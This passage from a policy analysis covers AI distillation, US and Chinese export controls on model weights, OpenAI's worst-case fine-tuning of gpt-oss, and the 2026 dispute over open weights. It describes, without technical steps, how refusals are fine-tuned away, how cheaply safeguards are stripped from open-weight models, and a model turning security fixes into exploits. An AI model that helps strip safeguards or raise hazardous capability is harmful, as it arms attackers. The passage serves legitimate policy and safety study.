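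The advisory recommends monitoring for unusual use, sharing intelligence and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Altered answers could spoil a distiller's training set without alerting the distiller. They could also mislead a legitimate customer whom the provider wrongly suspected, so altering answers seems a bad idea for medical or safety-critical work.

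Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, proposed in April, would direct the government to identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions against them. The bill had apparently not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to adopt it. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

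Sanctions might deter a large company that needs American suppliers or foreign customers. They would be less effective against shell companies, such as the one MiniMax allegedly used to run its own reselling service. They also could not remove capabilities that a student model had already learned.

The most forceful measure so far is a Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November, has required licences before certain overseas data centres can provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Anthropic argued in February that limits on chips also restrict distillation, because the student's developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects. That is true, but the constraint is probably weak for a company that already has a good base model, since one pass over 32 billion tokens takes less than a thousandth of the computation of pretraining on 36 trillion.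 The rule matters more for training the next base model. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all access to overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

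## Licensing the export of weights: the US rule of 2025 and China's draft of 2026

The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas computing also repealed an earlier American rule that would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the largest models abroad. China had proposed a similar requirement a month before. States already license exports of weapons, machine tools and advanced chips, which lets officials refuse a sale while the goods are still in the country. Weights are harder to control this way because they are easy to copy.

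### The American entry for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the list of controlled items. 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese think tank's translation of the rule, describes the entry as covering certain advanced dual-use models (those with both civilian and military applications) with closed weights (those the developer has not published).

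Entry 4E091 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 executive order. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country, although some exporters could use exceptions. A worldwide requirement makes more sense for weights than for chips, because a recipient in a friendly country could forward a perfect copy of the weights and still have its own.

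BIS also claimed authority over some models trained outside the United States. If a foreign company trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to American export controls, it would have needed an American licence to export the weights. Without this provision, a developer could have avoided the rule by training in a data centre abroad.

That claim depends on how much the foreign developer relies on American chips. China Telecom pretrained its open-weight model Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active at a time, and is far from the largest Chinese model. But a rule based on American chips will cover fewer models as more developers learn to train without them.

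The 2025 US rule exempted published weights. American export regulations generally leave out technology that is already public, since a licence can't stop a foreigner from downloading it. As a result, a company needed a licence to send a large model to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post the same model for the whole world.

### Building on published weights

A hospital group might fine-tune a published model on its patients' records and keep the new weights private. If the original training run took more than 10²⁶ operations, the total including fine-tuning would too. Because the new weights are unpublished, the group would then need a licence to install its model in a branch abroad, even though the branch could already download the nearly identical original.

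To avoid this, the rule included an allowance. A private model built on a published one stayed outside the entry if the additional training did not exceed

allowance = the higher of 10²⁵ operations and 10% of the training operations

If the published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance is 10% of that, or 3 × 10²⁵, because this is more than 10²⁵. A company could export its version without a licence if it added 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but not if it added 5 × 10²⁵.

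The flat figure of 10²⁵ mattered only if the published model took between 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Above that range, 10% was the higher number, and below it, adding 10²⁵ operations would leave the total under the threshold.

The allowance of 10²⁵ operations was big enough for almost any ordinary adaptation and for most dangerous ones. It is about six times the estimated computation for pretraining Qwen3-8B, and nearly 800,000 times what O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology. The European Union's test for when a modified model counts as new is looser still, with a threshold of a third of the original model's computation. A company with the right data could probably have made a published model much more capable in virology while staying well within the US limit.

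### Repeal without a trial

Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries the rule had put in a second tier. The tiers were part of the system for chips, so BIS seems to have dropped the entry for weights mainly because of its objections to the rest of the rule.

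The text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded it in the interim rule released on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule states that the old one "has never been enforced".

There is therefore no record of how many licences companies would have requested, how long BIS would have taken to decide on them, or whether any developer would have published its weights to avoid applying for one. The United States no longer has an export-control entry for weights in general, though in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against two named hosted models.

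### China's three thresholds

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated an earlier version of the catalogue, one part lists technologies that nobody may export from China, and a much longer part lists those whose export the state restricts. Exporters of restricted technologies need a licence.

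In recent years the ministries had mostly added methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. These additions protected industries in which China leads.

Under the annex to Announcement 48, an AI model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it is among the world's leading models, which the draft defines as the global top ten. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, confirms that meeting any one of these criteria is enough.

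The licence would cover a model's "core technology", which includes the finished weights, important checkpoints, source code, the model's design, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. A foreign company that learned those methods could use them in its own models, so the draft protects Chinese know-how as well as individual copies of models.

China's draft may have taken its figure of 10²⁶ from the American rule. The rule's Chinese translators wrote in May 2025 that they hoped their work would help the relevant government departments, and the Ministry of Commerce says it consulted international practice. But California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the same number, so the match is only weak evidence that the draft borrowed from the American rule.

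The top-ten condition is by far the vaguest. ChinaTalk reports that the draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industry platforms, and lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency among the qualities that count. The draft names no ranking, and rankings often disagree. A fairly weak model could qualify because many people use it. Another could qualify because it did well on a safety test, although that would be a poor reason to restrict it.

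The ranking applies at the time of export, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the international law firm Akin. A developer might therefore need a licence to export a model in October but not the following March, if ten better models had come out by then. This timing is more reasonable if the purpose is to protect a technological lead than if it is to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because a model is no less useful to an attacker when it drops to eleventh place.

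### Training on "important data"

Press accounts disagreed about whether these thresholds apply to every model or only to models trained on certain Chinese data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the restriction covers models that are trained on "important data" and also either have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) listed the data and the thresholds as separate grounds for restriction, citing the South China Morning Post.

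Shivam's version is correct. Both law firms list training on important data as a separate ground, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the exclusions for that ground do not apply to the three thresholds. A model with three trillion parameters would therefore need a licence whatever its training data, and a much smaller model might need one because of its data alone.

China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Under the draft, a developer that trains a model on such data and then offers it as a service would need a licence to export the model, even if the data never leaves China. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

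The draft excludes a model from the important-data entry if the public can lawfully obtain the data. It also excludes a model if the important data makes up at most 0.1% of its training data, provided the important data does not substantially improve research ability in a core technology, the developer takes the necessary security measures and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If regulators measure the share in tokens, 0.1% of the corpus for Qwen3-8B would be 36 billion tokens, over a hundred times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attempt to restore a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. The condition on research ability may therefore matter more than the percentage.

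### Which Chinese models would need a licence

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have reached the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that. The parameter threshold is more restrictive. ChinaTalk counts four models above it since mid-2024: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

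Chinese developers have fewer chips than their American rivals, and many design large models that use only a small fraction of their parameters on each token. The name of the last Qwen model indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. On the usual estimate, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after training on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

or nearly five times the corpus for Qwen3-8B. A limit on total parameters therefore catches models that a limit on computation would miss. However, a developer who wanted to avoid a licence could simply build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. Alibaba seems unlikely to bother, since it said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion.

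The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, so a model that meets a threshold does not always need a licence. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Southern Window, gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an example. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the limit, but it is in the top ten. DeepSeek has published the complete weights under a permissive licence, so the draft would not restrict their export. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would also be exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 would not, because Baidu has kept it closed.

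The immediate effect would therefore be small. The requirement would mostly concern closed models and future releases.

### How the model reaches a foreign user

How the draft treats a restricted model also depends on how its developer offers it abroad. The Ministry of Commerce told journalists, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

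| How the developer offers a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Access through an API (a connection for other software), app or website | No export licence |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| The model on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| The model on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
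| New publication of the weights | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The exclusion for APIs keeps most of the Chinese companies' foreign business free of licensing. It makes sense for controlling copies, because foreign API users don't receive the weights. But they can still ask the model for dangerous help or collect its answers for distillation, and an export licence for weights has no effect on either.

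The exclusion for lightweight versions is less clear. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not defined how far a developer must compress or distil a model to qualify. A loose definition could let a company export a copy that kept most of the original's abilities.

Oddly, China's draft would treat publication more leniently than a private transfer. A Chinese company that gave its weights to one foreign hospital would need an ordinary licence, with a named recipient whom officials could check. If it instead posted the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them, it could expect an automatic licence, which the ministry says it will grant almost as soon as the company files.

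This is backwards for someone worried about proliferation, but more understandable for a government that wants its companies to be paid for their technology and also wants foreigners to build on Chinese models. ChinaTalk classes the entry on large models as mainly intellectual property protection. The ministry cites safety as a reason for the AI controls, but the danger it describes is malicious code that non-state groups could use against infrastructure.

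Announcement 48 addresses biological weapons more directly in its section on biomedicine. Akin reports that it would ban exports of gain-of-function technology, which alters pathogens to give them new abilities. That entry covers laboratory techniques, and none of the three thresholds for large models measures what a model can do in biology or chemistry. Evo 2 is far below both the computation and the parameter thresholds. A Chinese model like it would probably need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten for some specialised ability, and might not need one even then.

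### Registration before the final rules

The licences are still a proposal, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the listed technologies, and must also register exports already under way. They must name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate its value. Officials can then see where the technology is going, but registration is not a licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement.

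Companies must register if they transfer ownership of the technology abroad or license it for use there, if a foreign party comes to own or control it, or if the ministry specifically tells them to. The condition about foreign control describes a situation like that of Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent.

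The Manus case matters for weights because a buyer who acquires a company also gets every copy of the weights it holds. An export rule that covered only file transfers would not cover such a purchase.

It is less clear whether a developer must register before publishing weights. Each company has to judge whether its export requires registration. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group.

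The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Akin wrote on 20 November that both the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were still unsettled, and that the government had not released all the details of the easier procedures. The ministries had apparently not issued the final catalogue by the end of November.

### What Chinese developers did that autumn

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November that several Chinese companies were becoming more cautious. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, a notable change for one of the most downloaded families of open-weight models. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

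The timing is only weak evidence that Announcement 48 made companies more cautious. Zhipu had already carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. The Ministry of Commerce had been consulting AI companies about export controls since at least July, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Companies could therefore have prepared for the draft before it appeared. They also had other reasons for caution. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and in early November, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI.

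The draft is a rather weak explanation for Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights. Had it published them, Alibaba could have expected an automatic licence once the new catalogue took effect, and it faces registration at most while the draft is pending. Commercial motives are at least as plausible, because a company can charge more easily for a model that nobody else can run. Doubts about whether the licence would be automatic might also have played a part.

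The reduced cyber abilities fit the draft better. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and disguising malicious code if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's summary mentions automatic licences only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. A developer whose model might fall under the ban would have good reason to weaken its cyber abilities before publishing it. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a reason that does not depend on the law. He said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm".

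It is hard to say how much protection the changes provide. Hy4 came out less than a month after the draft, which is enough time to add refusals or fine-tune a model, but probably too little to pretrain a large one on different data unless that work had already begun. If the companies only fine-tuned their models, someone with the weights might easily undo the change. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, favours removing material on cyber offence from the training data, but he told Bloomberg that no method can eliminate the risk.

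### Before and after publication

An export licence is most useful while the developer and its partners hold every copy. Officials can ask who will receive the weights and how the recipient will protect them, then refuse the licence or attach conditions. They can block the sale of a company that has a dangerous model, or keep the model's weights out of a foreign data centre with poor security.

The safety that licensing provides depends on what officials know about the model. Neither the American entry nor the Chinese thresholds required a test for CBRN-relevant capabilities. Size is a reasonable way to choose which models to review, but a licensing officer who knows only that a model has two trillion parameters has little basis for granting or refusing a license. The officer would need results from tests of the model, including tests done after further training.

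Once a model's weights are published, there is hardly anything left to license. Export controls then work only at the right chokepoints, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Access to large numbers of chips is probably one such chokepoint, at least for an actor who wants to do a lot of further training or serve many users. Restricting it does little to stop a small group that wants to run a downloaded model a few thousand times.

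An export licence could stop the spread of an open-weight model only before the model is first published. The American rule let developers publish such models without asking permission. China's draft keeps a formal licensing step before publication, even if the ministry intends to approve every application. If the ministry later decided that some models were too dangerous to publish, it could stop granting their licences automatically without creating a new system. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the faster procedure would mean in practice.

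China's draft exempts whatever is public when it takes effect, so a developer with a nearly finished model of more than two trillion parameters has a reason to publish early, as ChinaTalk points out. A developer in a hurry may also do less safety testing. The ministries could reduce the incentive to publish early by applying the licence to anything published after the date of the draft.

Export licences also do nothing about people inside the exporting country. Someone in Shanghai could misuse a Chinese model without exporting it, and someone in Berlin would not need a Chinese model if an American or French company had published one just as good. For CBRN risks, where one capable open-weight model anywhere could be enough, a national licence mostly delays access until another country's developers publish an equivalent. That delay is more useful for a model with a clear lead, which is the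 best argument for some version of the top-ten test, provided that the ranking measures dangerous abilities instead of popularity.

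## Testing a model as an attacker would change it: OpenAI's gpt-oss release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers acted as an attacker might, fine-tuning the larger model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They then measured how capable it had become.

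### Why refusals are the wrong thing to measure

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the danger by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of the experiment, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

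gpt-oss is a good example of how misleading the released version can be. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has a perfect score for avoiding unsafe answers to requests about violent crime on the company's standard test. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, it scored about zero, while experts score roughly 20%. But it scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues produced a version that refused almost nothing and had kept its general abilities, and after further training in biology the model beat the experts on the same questions. The original zero had told OpenAI nothing about what the weights contained.

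Besides removing refusals, an attacker can train the model to be better at a dangerous subject. Someone might do this by accident while improving a model for ordinary science.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, or $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so the attacker could have afforded the final run. They would presumably lack the data and staff to train such a model from scratch, and the money for failed runs.

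The researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods to make two versions of gpt-oss. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and the cybersecurity version on hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by tricking it.

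OpenAI tested whether either version reached "High", a threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this threshold. In July 2025, it had started treating another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### What the fine-tuned models could do

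The biology version was good at answering written questions but much weaker at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. One test, ProtocolQA, asks for the error in a published laboratory procedure. Every model in the model card scored below both the expert baseline of 54% and the median scientist's 42%. Another test uses 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that cannot be found online. A strong expert scores 36.4% on this test, and every model scored lower. These results are somewhat reassuring, because troubleshooting is a large part of what novices need help with.

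The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

The cybersecurity version came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level competition problems, but the training had barely improved it. It completed no attacks in simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

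OpenAI had also halved some of the biology data in pretraining. This seems to have achieved little, because o4-mini scored about the same on biology without any such reduction.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached High. The company cites this conclusion and the comparison with existing open-weight models as reasons for the release.

### What the reviewers questioned

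OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty procedures and created the test that uses unpublished procedures.

METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, was most concerned about the threshold. OpenAI had not published which scores would make a model High. It first described the decision as a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them or the reasoning behind them.

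The margin below the High threshold may have been small. METR describes o3 as close to High. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA, so a verdict of "below High" could have depended heavily on that test. METR asked for extra checks of ProtocolQA, and OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so it fixed the test and reran all the models. The published results show that fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3, but they don't show how close o3 was to the High threshold.

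The review was also narrow, since recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and that its conclusions did not change. The arrangement still seems much better than no review, because the reviewers saw details of the training data that OpenAI has not made public.

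### What such a test cannot show

A worst-case test can prove that someone can make a model dangerous but not that nobody can, because its score is only a lower bound on what an attacker might reach. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was small and incomplete and that they gave the models fairly simple tools. They also say that more pretraining, for instance on the documents OpenAI filtered out, might have added more than their method did.

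The bound also becomes less reliable over time. Training methods and software for running agents will keep improving, and people will be able to apply those improvements to gpt-oss for as long as anyone has a copy of the weights.

The test left out some attackers. METR points out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. The experiment covered only biology and cybersecurity, so it provides little evidence about nuclear or radiological weapons. The biology tests are mostly harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a high score on such questions need not mean that a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

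### When equal models are already public

OpenAI gave a second reason for releasing gpt-oss, which was that it would add little to what people could already download. This is the marginal-risk argument, and it compares two quantities:

marginal contribution = capability of the new model − capability of the best model already public

If the difference is close to zero, withholding the new model deprives legitimate users of it and barely improves safety, because an attacker who cannot get it will download the old one.

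For gpt-oss, the argument was reasonably well supported. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated how dangerous its rivals could become. Results were similar on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, an independent measure that combines many benchmarks into one score. There, gpt-oss-120b has 140.8 points and R1-0528 has 142.2, with an uncertainty of several points either way.

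However, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger contribution if OpenAI had made the comparison a little earlier that summer. When the comparison began, the main open-weight rival was R1-0528, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. Partway through, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, which were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, while Qwen3 Thinking has about twice as many parameters. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use might matter and that they did not measure it.

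The argument has a bigger problem when many developers use it, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Each can then add little risk while the total keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and said developers should also consider absolute risk. Five releases from Epoch AI's index illustrate the problem.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Uncertainty range |
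|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model's range overlaps with the previous model's, so each developer could have claimed that its model hardly differed from what was already public. But the ranges for the first and last models do not overlap. By January 2026, anyone could download a model that scored higher than o3, which scores 147.3 on this index. These scores measure general ability, and biological abilities may have grown faster or more slowly.

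A fixed ceiling would avoid the problem. A developer would withhold any model that crosses a set level of capability after worst-case fine-tuning, whatever other models are available. But the ceiling works only if every developer respects it. Once one developer has published a model above it, the others can correctly say that their own restraint protects nobody.

### Safeguards on released models in 2026

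Worst-case tests matter more because safeguards do not currently survive fine-tuning, which leaves the worst case further from the released version. RAND found safeguards cheap to remove from the few open-weight models it tested. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports a similar result for all 21 leading models that its researchers tested with FAR.AI, a non-profit. SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best models and refused none of the test tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

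Many attackers would not need to modify a model themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search of Hugging Face for models with their refusals removed returns more than 8,000 results.

Filtering the pretraining data has withstood much more hostile fine-tuning than safeguards added later. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still treats tamper-resistant training as unsolved, and RAND's Steph Guerra thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever achieve it. Defences that rely on an attacker's lack of skill will also become less useful as models get better at programming and can do more of the engineering for the attacker.

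Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but stronger refusals would protect only against people who use the model without modifying it.

### How much delay withholding a model buys

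The delay a company gains by keeping a dangerous model private depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, puts two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The lag was longer in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about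 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at the time, so the four-to-seven-month range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was comparable overall to a hosted model from December 2025, and in cybersecurity to one from February. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate, based on GLM-5.3, of a six- to seven-month gap in cybersecurity. The newsletter Interconnects cautions that such comparisons rely on simple test set-ups instead of the software in which people normally use the models. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its figures are not worst-case results. An attacker who fine-tuned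 one of the models might close part of the gap.

These lags measure how long ago hosted models were as good as today's open-weight ones. A company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long open-weight models will take to catch up with it, which can be longer. The five models in the table gained 9.4 points in just under 11 months. At that pace, closing a gap of eight points would take about nine months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months may therefore be too low an estimate of the catch-up time. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that hosted models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder.

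Even nine months is a short time to put slower precautions in place, such as changing how companies screen DNA orders. The marginal-risk argument can also be made in terms of this delay, which is much shorter for a developer only slightly ahead of the public models. At the same pace, withholding a model that is one point better than the best open-weight model would keep that level of ability from the public for about five weeks.

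A model can also be dangerous while it trails the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The lag is much less certain for biology, because AISI tested only cyber abilities and Epoch AI's index measures general ability. A company that withholds a model because it might help someone make a weapon therefore can't assume that this will delay the danger by either four or nine months.

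The lag also depends on what other developers decide. If every developer near the front withheld models above the same level, the lag would last until a newcomer caught up. This is one reason the July 2026 dispute was about rules for open weights in general.

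## Whether to restrict open weights: the dispute of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, many American companies were using Chinese open-weight models, which cost less than the best American ones and were good enough for much of their work. After reports that officials in Washington might ban the practice, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies published an open letter on 24 July defending open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later. He and the companies disagreed more about whether a government should ever stop a developer from publishing weights than about Chinese models.

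### The letter and the reply

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies had signed the letter when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it. CBS News put the July number at more than 70, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the text, gives more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly sell closed models. EleutherAI, which helped run the Deep Ignorance experiments, also signed, but Anthropic did not.

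The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers keep control of their data. They concede "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in a model anyone can inspect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. The letter discusses cyberattacks but never mentions biological or chemical weapons.

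In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's for its army and police, whether or not it publishes them. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he thinks open weights may carry more risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

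Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He conceded that the tests would have to be global to work, but thought China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

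His denial is accurate, since he does not want to ban open weights as a category. But he did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that does badly in the tests. If the government could block its release, the tests would amount to a ban on some open-weight models. Otherwise, they would protect people only when developers chose to act on the results. A company whose closed model got the same results could still sell access to it behind filters, so even tests that applied equally to open and closed models would restrict open-weight developers more.

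Critics suspected Anthropic of a commercial motive. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban whatever makes open-weight models good, and pointed out that it has never released one. But the letter's supporters have commercial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that Nvidia profits from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their own models and are preparing to go public. The Decoder adds that OpenAI is reportedly lobbying against open weights even though it signed the letter.

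These interests are a reason to check both sides' factual claims, but they do little to settle the dispute. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, which would have helped Anthropic's sales fairly directly, and this counts somewhat in his favour. But the measures he does support would hurt the same competitors.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Both sides accept that published weights cannot be recalled. They disagree about what follows from this, and much of the answer depends on whether wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

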